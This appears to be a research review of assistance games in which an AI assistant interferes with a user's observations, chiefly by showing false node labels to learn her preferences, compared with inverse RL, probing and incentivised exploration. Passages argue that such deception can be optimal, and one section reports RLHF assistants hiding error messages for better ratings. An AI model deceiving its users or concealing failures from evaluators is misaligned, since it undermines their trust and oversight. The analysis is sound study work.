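In their impact statement, Emmons and colleagues say that assistants may interfere for both good and bad reasons. They suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. They do not test either idea, but the node game shows that timing matters.

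The query still works if the rule is announced in advance, as long as enough of the displayed choices are genuine and the labels do not reveal the brand, because the user still follows the label. The announcement also removes much of the objection about trust, because a screen with a notice that some labels are false no longer implies that every label is true.

Marking each false label as it appears would stop the query from working. The human would know that both nodes were CPU nodes, and if she could also see the brands, she would choose by brand, as she would with an honest display. Transparency about when interference occurs, taken literally, would have this effect.

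The assistant could instead tell her just after she chooses. By then it has learned her type, and if the job has not started, it can show her the true descriptions and let her switch. Suppose switching is free but the assistant offers it only when the labels were false. An informed user then earns 1 by following the label, since she gets her favourite type if the choice is genuine and can switch to her favourite brand if it isn't. She would earn only 0.5 by going against the label, so she follows it, and the expected total is 11, as high as with a free message. The remaining drawback is the trouble of choosing twice. The offer has to be limited to false labels because if she could always switch, her first pick would have no consequences and she would have no reason to follow the label.

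Letting the user override the filter before she chooses works less well. With the filter on, an informed user expects 0.75 from the present job; with it off, she is certain to get 1. A myopic user who treats the switch as she treats the nodes will always turn the filter off, and the expected total will drop from 10.75 to 8.5. The paper's definition might not cover this choice, since turning off a filter could count as changing the state. A user who thinks ahead would leave the filter on, but saying which type she prefers would be even better.

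But people are not equally short-sighted all the time. Someone who picks whatever is best for her current task may still agree, when she sets up the assistant, to occasional false labels that she can correct afterwards. The query would then have her consent and still work.

### Concealment for a better rating

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a different kind of concealment, which arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In one example, an assistant hides the error messages from a failed installation because evaluators who see no error rate it more highly. Emmons, who worked on both papers, compared this in an interview with Filan (*RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*) to a child who is told to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the furniture so that he can go and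 play. If evaluators knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic, ratings would match real performance and hiding errors would gain nothing. The node query can still work when the user has the same knowledge. Its purpose also differs, since the node assistant gives up some of the user's present reward, and its own, to serve her better later, whereas the assistant that hides errors is after a better rating. Lang and colleagues proved a general result for cases where the state alone determines what evaluators see. Compared with a truly optimal policy that the ratings would not select, a policy that is best by the ratings but not in fact must make evaluators overestimate it more, give up real performance to correct their underestimates, or both. Emmons and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues,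 in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

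## How does this query differ from other ways of learning from a person's choices?

A choice shows only how a person ranks the options she believes she has, so changing those options changes which preferences her choice can reveal. The false GPU label changes them by altering what the user believes. A learner (the system trying to infer her preferences) can also change the real task, provoke a reaction, or ask about imagined cases. In a related problem from economics, a planner withholds information so that people try something they would otherwise avoid.

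*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) states the principle mathematically. Suppose each option has a score on several features, and its value to the person is a weighted sum of those scores, with her preferences as the weights. If every option has the same score on some feature, she chooses the same way whatever weight she gives it, and no amount of watching will reveal that weight. Two CPU nodes have the same score on "is a GPU node", so the assistant learns nothing about her preference for node type when the display is honest. The filter makes the scores appear to differ.

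### Changing the real task

Amin and colleagues consider a person whose general preferences stay the same across tasks, while each task adds its own known reward. In their example of an autonomous car, a reward for parking in a space is easy to write down, but what counts as courteous driving is hard to specify. The person cannot state her general preferences, but she can show the best way to do any given task.

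If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find a person's preferences by repeated halving. Suppose the value she places on being in a certain place is between −1 and 1, and a neutral place is worth 0. The learner first sets a task in which she can stay or leave for the neutral place. If she stays, the value is at least 0. The learner then adds a penalty of 0.5 for staying. If she now leaves, the value is between 0 and 0.5. Each demonstration halves the range, so seven are enough to estimate the value to within 0.01.

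The number of demonstrations doesn't depend on the number of places, because each demonstration shows what she would do from every place. This is a generous assumption. If she showed only one path from one starting point, the learner in this construction would learn about only one place from each demonstration.

Learning is much slower when the learner has to take tasks as they come. The learner proposes a way to do each task, and the person corrects it if the proposal's reward falls short of the best possible by more than a set tolerance. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound proved by Amin and colleagues is about 1,570 corrections. That is an upper limit for the worst possible sequence of tasks, and the tolerance applies to lost reward rather than to the preference itself, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. But they also prove that, in the worst case, the number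 of mistakes any method makes grows at least in proportion to the number of features.

The node filter is like one step of the halving search. One step is enough because the second job depends only on which type the user prefers, not on how strongly. If the assistant needed to know how long she would wait for a GPU, it could attach invented waiting times to the false labels and narrow the range of possible answers. She would lose another 0.5 on average in each round with two CPU nodes, or 3.5 over seven such rounds.

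Amin and colleagues point out that the 2016 assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has only one environment, so it is limited to what a single task can reveal. They suggest combining the two approaches. The filter does something similar by adding what only appears to be a second task.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) lets the learner change the expert's surroundings. In the paper's maze, an expert walks to one of three goal squares while avoiding lava. Reaching a goal earns 1, stepping on lava loses 1, and each further step reduces the value of a goal by a tenth, so the expert heads for the nearest goal. The learner can move the walls, but not the goals or the lava. If the maze were fixed, the learner would see the same walk every time and never discover the other two goals.

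To choose a layout, the learner finds the policy that would do best on average, given its current beliefs about the rewards. It then looks for the maze in which that policy would fall furthest short of what someone who knew the rewards could earn. The learner therefore focuses on gaps in its knowledge that would affect behaviour, and avoids mazes that nobody can solve, since every policy does equally badly in those.

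After three mazes, with two walks in each, the learner had located all three goals and the strips of lava. A fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. Mazes with random walls did not reveal all three goals either, and some of them had no way through.

The advantage of choosing the environment was less consistent in simulated control tasks. The learner received 50 demonstrations, either all in one environment or spread over several, and then used the reward it had inferred in ten new environments. The table gives average scores in the new environments, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance.

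| Task | Learner chooses environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |

For Hopper and HalfCheetah, random variety did about as well as careful choice, since the gaps of 4 and 5 points are small compared with the standard errors. An assistant on a cluster may get some of this variety without having to create it if the available nodes change from day to day.

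A person in a redesigned maze sees real walls, so she judges her options correctly and picks the best one. Her loss comes from the extra distance. With the maze's discount, a goal five steps further away is worth 59% as much to her.

If the node assistant could rent a GPU node, it could also offer the user a real choice. When both nodes are CPU nodes, replacing one would bring the total to 11 minus the rent, because the user would get her favourite type while revealing it. This beats the filter's 10.5 if the rent is below 0.5. The case for a false label therefore depends on real alternatives being expensive or unavailable.

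### Provoking a reaction

A driver who wants to change lanes may edge over slightly to see whether the car alongside makes room. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave an autonomous car the ability to plan such moves. It wants to know whether another driver is attentive or distracted, and it proceeds as follows:

1. It has a model of what each kind of driver is trying to do. The distracted driver in the model gives less weight to avoiding collisions.
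2. It predicts how each kind would react to each manoeuvre it could make.
3. It favours the manoeuvre that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, but also counts its ordinary driving goals, such as avoiding a crash.
4. It watches the reaction and updates its belief.

Suppose the car thinks the other driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the car stays in its lane, both kinds of driver carry on as before and it learns nothing. Suppose that if it edges over, an attentive driver slows down 90% of the time and a distracted one 20%. Edging over then reduces the car's uncertainty to about 0.6 bits on average. The car does this same calculation, though the numbers here are invented.

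Sadigh and colleagues tested the car with eight people aged 21 to 26 in a simple driving simulator. The participants either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. To probe them, the car edged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into an intersection. In a comparison condition, it only watched. Across both conditions, the car's average estimate of the probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for those on the phone. Its estimates were more accurate for both kinds of driver when it probed.

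The study is small, and the car learned about a person's state of attention rather than their preferences, but the same method could in principle apply to goals and preferences. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) used probing to uncover a driver's underlying utility, and in simulation this improved the driver's experience compared with passive learning.

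A probe burdens mostly the other driver, who has to slow down or make room for a car that is pursuing its own goals. In the study, the car did moderate its behaviour when the driver seemed distracted, by returning to its lane, braking less sharply or backing away from the intersection. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people would accept being probed, and they warn that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response.

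The probe differs from the node filter in what the person gets wrong. The driver sees the car's movement accurately but may not realise it is a test. The movement also changes the state of the road, so it is not observation interference under Emmons and colleagues' definition, which compares actions with the same effect on the state.

Sadigh and colleagues suggest that a robot helping a person with a task could commit to one possible goal and see whether the person objects. The node assistant could try this if the user had a chance to overrule it. It would show her an honest display, let her pick her favourite brand, and then schedule the second job on the type it thought she was more likely to want. If objecting lowers her total by k and she has to object half the time, the expected total with two CPU nodes is 11 − k/2, which is better than the filter's 10.5 if k is below 1.

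This would work even with a myopic user, because correcting a wrong node for the current job immediately gains her 10. Emmons and colleagues' game doesn't allow this, because the assistant moves last. In practice, she would have to notice the mistake before it does damage.

### Asking about imagined cases

Some informative situations are too dangerous to create or too rare to wait for. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a train from a track with several people on it to a track with fewer. One moral view judges the decision by the number of people harmed, while another forbids actively harming anyone. The two views agree in ordinary cases, such as when one track is empty, so a learner that saw only those cases could not tell which view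 a person held. It could find out by describing the unusual case and asking.

A method called ReQueST begins without the user, by exploring an environment at random and training a model that can generate realistic sequences of events. It then searches the model for sequences that would be useful to ask about, and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict her labels, and an agent acts on their predictions.

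The system looks for four kinds of sequence. The first kind is one whose label the networks disagree about. The second has a very high predicted reward, which the user can correct if the behaviour is bad. The third has a very low predicted reward, so that the training data include enough unsafe behaviour. The fourth is unlike anything the user has already labelled. The system also has to balance usefulness against realism, since it can produce sequences that the user can't make sense of if realism has no weight, and never produces anything unusual if realism has too much.

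In a simulated navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and the resulting agent never entered one. The comparison methods learned to recognise none of them, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The users were also simulated, and the method assumes that a user knows which outcomes are good and which are unsafe, so the experiments did not test for hypothetical bias in real people.

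ReQueST's user spends time labeling outcomes but doesn't experience them, and she knows they are imaginary. The node filter presents an imaginary option as a real one. This avoids hypothetical bias, but the user must live with a choice she made on false information. The filter's option must also be more realistic, because its user has to think it could well be true, whereas ReQueST's user only has to understand the case she is shown.

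### Withholding information so that people explore

The closest formal parallel to the node query is economic research on incentivised exploration. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) describes a benign "principal", such as a recommendation platform, that can advise people but cannot make them comply. Each person wants the option that looks best now. Somebody has to try the other options to find out how good they are, but whoever does so risks a worse result, while the benefit goes to people who choose later.

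Kremer, Mansour and Perry began this line of research in 2014. In their model, as *Bayesian Exploration* (2016) summarises it, one person arrives in each round and chooses between two actions. They found the principal's best policy for the case where each action's reward never changes.

An example with invented numbers shows how withholding information can help. Users arrive one at a time and choose between nodes A and B, whose quality is fixed and the same for everyone. Node A is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8, and node B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. The first user picks A because its average of 6 is higher than B's average of 5. The principal sees the result.

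If the principal publishes the result, the second user tries B when A turned out to be worth 4. When A turned out to be worth 8, she and everyone after her choose A, so nobody finds out whether B is worth 10.

Suppose the principal keeps the result to itself and only makes a recommendation. It recommends B whenever A is worth 4, and one time in four when A is worth 8. A second user who knows this rule and hears "B" concludes that there is an 80% chance that A is worth 4. She expects 4.8 from A and 5 from B, so she follows the advice. When A is worth 8, she loses 3 on average, but later users gain an average of 1 each, because half the time they learn that B is worth 10. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if more than three users come after her.

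Slivkins calls this kind of approach hidden persuasion. It resembles the filter that the user knows about. In both cases, a benevolent party uses its control over what a short-sighted person knows to get her to make a choice that may be worse for her now. She follows the signal because it is usually worth following and she can't tell when it isn't.

However, the principal and the node assistant learn different things. The principal wants to know how good B is and learns this from the result. It learns nothing about the second user from her choice of B, since everyone in the example has the same tastes. The node assistant already knows what each type of node does and learns about the user from her choice alone. It would learn just as much if it never found out how the first job went.

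The people who benefit also differ. In the example, the second user bears a loss to produce information that helps strangers, while the node user bears the loss on her first job and may benefit on her second. Knowing her taste helps only with her own later jobs, whereas a discovery about node B helps everyone who uses the cluster. An assistant that serves many people with different tastes has to make a separate query for each one.

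Withholding a result does not always lead to an experiment. If A were worth either 6 or 8, it would always be worth more than B's average of 5, so no recommendation rule could persuade an informed user to try B first. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) assumes conditions that let a principal eventually get people to try every option. It also describes later work that drops those conditions and tries to explore whatever can be explored. The node filter has a similar limit when its false labels always follow the brand.

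Outside information can also defeat the method. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) criticises earlier papers for assuming that the principal knows everything the users know. In the example, a second user who heard from a colleague that A was worth 8 would ignore the advice to try B. Likewise, with the node filter, a user who could check the hardware through another program would see two CPU nodes and choose by brand. If the assistant didn't know she had checked, it would mistake her choice of brand for a preference about type and might schedule the second job on the wrong node.

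*Bayesian Exploration* mentions another version in which the principal can pay people to explore. A payment would also help with the node user, who would answer a question about GPUs if the reward for answering were immediate and outweighed the effort. The assistant would then not need to hide anything from her.

### The methods compared

The table sets the node filter beside the other methods.

| Method | What the learner alters | What the person knows | What the learner finds out | What it costs her |
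|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks or surroundings (Amin and colleagues; Kleine Buening and colleagues) | The real task | Her true options, though perhaps not why she has them | The rewards behind her behaviour | Time and effort on tasks that suit the learner |
| Probing (Sadigh and colleagues) | Its own movements, and so the situation she faces | What the car does, but not necessarily why | Whether she is paying attention | Slowing down or making room, with some added risk |
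| Imagined cases (Reddy and colleagues) | Nothing real | That the cases are imaginary | Which outcomes she considers good, neutral or unsafe | Time spent labelling |
| Incentivised exploration (Slivkins) | What she knows about earlier results | Possibly the rule, but not whether she is part of an experiment | How good the options are | Sometimes a worse option, for the benefit of later users |
| Node filter (Emmons and colleagues) | The description of her options | Possibly the rule, but not which labels are false | Which type of node she prefers | Her favourite brand, half the time, when both nodes are CPU nodes |

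## Do people choose as the result assumes, and has the effect been observed?

The argument for the node filter assumes that the human ignores what her choice will teach the assistant and correctly picks whichever option is best for her now. If she does try to teach, the assistant may be able to learn her preferences from an accurate display. If she makes mistakes, it may draw the wrong conclusion from what she chooses when shown a false display.

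### People who know that something is learning from them

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people doing a task with people showing someone else how to do it. In their first experiment, 59 online participants moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. The doing group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the showing group earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. Players could reach one of the goals by two equally long routes, right and then up, or up and then right, but going right first also fits a player heading for a different goal in the lower right. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, the showing group took the clearer route 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the doing group (p < 0.001).

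In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Some colours were safe and others lost them 2 points. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were showing it made detours through several safe colours, and some looped back and forth between two of them.

The people in the showing groups were clearly thinking about the learner, but the researchers had told them to, and they gave up almost nothing to signal. In the second experiment, the safe tiles were worth 0, so a detour took time but lost no points. A myopic human can also pick the more informative of two equally good options, so a harder test is whether she would accept a worse option to send a signal.

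Some people do not teach through their actions even when their task is to teach. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), 84 people taught others by demonstration in a game about collecting objects of different value. Most played for the highest score, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of people playing alone (p = 0.35). Their lower-scoring rounds also showed no clear teaching strategy, such as collecting a single object to communicate its value. Another group taught by chat and could write what objects were worth, as in "pink is high positive". This is close to the behavior Emmons and colleagues find plausible, in which people act on immediate reward and use words to communicate.

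Listeners on a music service are more like the node user, since nobody asks them to teach. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people. Their "naive" listener, who responds to each song in the way that is best for her at that moment, is essentially the myopic human. The researchers told about half the listeners to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the study was about the general population's taste. Everyone heard random songs, so the two groups differed only in what they believed.

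Listeners who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes in a five-minute session and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. Cen and colleagues also varied what they told people about the algorithm. People told that it gave more weight to likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that it gave more weight to listening time.

Clicking "like" takes almost no effort, so these extra clicks are more like messages than sacrifices of enjoyment. The skipping is better evidence against myopia. Listeners who expected recommendations spent about a fifth less time on each song, which Cen and colleagues interpret as moving through songs quickly to give more feedback instead of enjoying the music. People with more to gain also seemed to respond more strongly. Expecting recommendations added 4.7 ratings among people who used music services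 more than once a week, compared with 1.5 among the rest.

In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described shaping their recommendations on real platforms, and 28% did not. These figures are rough because a language model classified the answers, and its count of the first group had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between runs. One participant said that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm" and described giving a thumbs-up to a song they hated in order to hear similar bands.

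The clearest evidence that people will give something up comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Treiman, Ho and Kool, in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied how people respond to such offers when their decisions train an AI system. They reported five further studies in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a summary from their university, WashU. People who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it lost them money. WashU also reports that they kept doing so after hearing that their decisions no longer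 trained anything.

That persistence suggests some of the behaviour is habit rather than calculation. In 2025, Treiman and colleagues ran three more experiments to test whether people training an AI deliberate or follow intuition and social norms. The answer matters for the node game because a person would have to work out that her choice between two CPU nodes could inform the assistant about GPUs. A general habit of insisting on fairness would not lead her to work that out.

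The claim that people ignore what can be inferred from their choices is therefore too strong. But the case for the filter requires only that a person won't accept the worse node to send a signal with no agreed meaning. The signals in these studies needed no agreement, because rejecting an unfair offer already expresses a demand for fairness and liking a rock song already suggests a taste for rock. By contrast, choosing an Intel node gives no information about GPU preferences unless people expect the two preferences to go together.

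### Mistaking one kind of chooser for another

An assistant usually can't tell whether a particular person is trying to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) distinguish a "literal" human, who pursues her own reward without regard to the learner, from a "pedagogic" human, who chooses actions to inform a robot that expects literal behaviour. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of human it expects, and ask whether it is worse to mistake a literal human for a pedagogic one or the reverse.

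They proved that when the players share a reward, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The proof has two steps:

1. The literal robot plays a best response to the literal human, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot cannot help her.
2. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does, because she is pedagogic precisely in order to help it.

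Taking a teacher literally is therefore the safer mistake. Milli and Dragan then used the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment to test how well each robot could infer which colours were safe. As expected, the literal robot did better with people who were just doing the task. It also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, but that difference was not significant.

One reason is that people vary. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were supposed to be teaching. In simulations where only 70% of people taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This does not fully explain the result, since at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have done better. Real people must also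 have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

A better model of behaviour may not help, because a model that predicts people's choices more accurately can be worse at inferring what they want. Milli and Dragan constructed a small example of this. The better predictor does well on a choice that only one kind of person makes, but either model can interpret that choice. When both kinds of people make the same choice, the better predictor is less accurate at inferring which kind made it. For the node assistant, too, knowing how GPU users' choices differ from CPU users' choices is more important than predicting which processor a user will pick.

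The theorem does not cover the coded choice in the node game, because its second step fails there. In this game, it is safer for the assistant to wrongly assume a code than to wrongly ignore one. With an honest display of two CPU nodes, a human whose code the assistant ignores does worse than a literal human (5.5 against 6). An assistant that looks for a code in a literal human's choice loses nothing if it has no idea of her type.

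The literal assumption is again the safer one, as it was in the experiments, when the assistant would have to give up a good guess to look for a code. For example, if 80% of users prefer GPU nodes, an assistant that guesses "GPU" for a literal human gets 9 on average, while one that looks for a code gets only 6. If the human is using a code, an assistant that ignores it gets 8.5.

### How errors and strategy affect the query

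The following calculations, which are not in the papers, use the earlier payoffs and again consider a pair of CPU nodes. Suppose the human picks the option she likes less with probability e, whether she is choosing by brand on an honest display or by type on a filtered one. The expected payoff is then 0.5 + 10(1 − e) with the filter and (1 − e) + 5 with the honest display.

| How often she picks the wrong option | Honest display | Filter |
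|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| 30% | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The filter is better at any error rate below one half. Each error does more harm with the filter because her choice then determines the important second job, but an unreliable answer is still better than a random guess by the assistant.

A better-informed assistant gains less from an unreliable answer. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that she prefers GPU nodes, the filter is worthwhile only when she errs less than one time in six. If she never erred, the filter would be worthwhile even with the assistant up to 95% sure, as calculated earlier.

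Telling the user about the filter can make her less accurate. A common model of human error, called Boltzmann rationality, sets the probability of choosing an option in proportion to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is very high she almost never errs. With β = 3, a user who believes the labels sees a difference of 1 between the nodes and picks the wrong label about 5% of the time. A user who knows that half of these labels are false expects a difference of only 0.5, so she picks the wrong one about 18% of the time. In this model, disclosure therefore lowers the filter's expected total from about 10.0 to 8.7, although a perfectly accurate user would behave the same way with or without it.

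Strategic answers can be harder to correct than random errors. Some of Cen and colleagues' participants avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they did not want a feed full of similar ones. A cluster user who prefers GPUs might likewise pick the CPU label for fear that the assistant would put every later job on an expensive GPU node. If a tenth of users did this, the effect would on average be the same as a 10% error rate. If the errors are random, the assistant can reduce that rate to 2.8% by making two more queries and taking the majority answer. But a user with a consistent strategy would give the same misleading answer each time.

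The filter still works under other strategies. For example, a user who wants the assistant to know she likes GPUs will pick the GPU label, as a myopic user would.

If some users followed a code, the assistant could also learn something from an honest display. Suppose a fraction s of users follow the same code, the rest pick by brand, and the assistant interprets every choice by the code. The expected total is then 6 + 4.5s. If 70% followed the code, the total would be 9.15, still less than the filter's 10.5. The incentive to interfere shrinks as more users follow the code, but in this game it disappears only when all of them do.

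### What the paper's simulation tested

Emmons and colleagues ran a simulation of their own, but it concerns the other two incentives, which are conveying what the assistant knows and helping a human who makes mistakes. The game has five products, each worth the sum of two attributes drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees one attribute of every product. The assistant privately observes the other attribute for between zero and five products, then hides up to four products. The human picks from the rest, judging only by the attribute she sees. Her β ranges from 0.01 to 100. They ran 30,000 trials to estimate the average payoff in each setting.

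When β is 0.01, the human chooses almost at random, and an assistant with two private observations does best by hiding four products, which makes the choice for her. As she becomes more accurate, hiding products wastes more of what she knows, and the assistant has to weigh that loss against the value of its own information. An assistant with no private observations should hide nothing, and it gains more from hiding as it gets more of them.

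One can work out by hand the averages for a human who never errs. These averages are not from the paper, but they show the same pattern.

| Assistant's private observations | Hides none | Hides 1 | Hides 2 | Hides 3 | Hides 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

None of this is relevant to preference queries, because the game ends when the human picks a product. The assistant has no later decision to make, so it gains nothing from learning what she likes. A query could help the assistant only if the game had at least one more move, such as the assistant choosing another product for her.

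Emmons and colleagues leave tests with human participants to future work, along with games that include preference queries. In their ICML summary, they describe the work as theoretical and as a foundation for studying interference in practice. The evidence for the query itself is therefore the proof and the node example.

### Trained assistants that learned to seek information

The nearest early experiment is in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019), which trained pairs of neural networks to collect objects together on a small grid. The principal network was told which of two kinds of object to collect, while the assistant network usually had to infer it. Both received the same reward, and they could communicate only by moving around.

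In one version, each agent could see only the squares next to it. The assistant learned to follow the principal until a move gave away the target, then collected objects alone. In another version, the assistant already knew the target half the time, and each move by the principal reduced the reward by 0.1, which discouraged the principal from volunteering information. When the assistant did not know the target, it learned to move into the principal's view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one step closer only if the object was worth collecting. Woodward and colleagues describe this as asking and answering a question.

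The assistant's move is a kind of implicit query, since the assistant can't ask in words and the move prompts a revealing response. But the assistant changes its real position and gives the principal more to see, and the game offers no way to hide or relabel an object, so the move doesn't interfere with observations. The principal also trained alongside the assistant and learned to accept the penalty for moving because its answer would help them both later, so it isn't myopic. In that respect, its behaviour is closer to a coded choice than to the choice of a node user who just picks the label she likes.

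Woodward and colleagues also tested trained assistants with ten people, who each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. The people averaged 4.2 with help and 3.8 alone. A trained agent playing alone averaged 3.9, so people chose nearly as well as the agent in this simple task. But in 12% of games, the assistant misread the person and collected only the wrong kind of object. Without those games, the average with help was 4.7, about the same as for two agents that had trained together.

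Some of the agents' habits were arbitrary. In the version where the assistant follows the principal, both agents tended to make the same first move, but its direction differed between training runs. This made agents from different runs less compatible, and Woodward and colleagues expected such habits to transfer poorly to people. They suggested training each assistant with many different partners.
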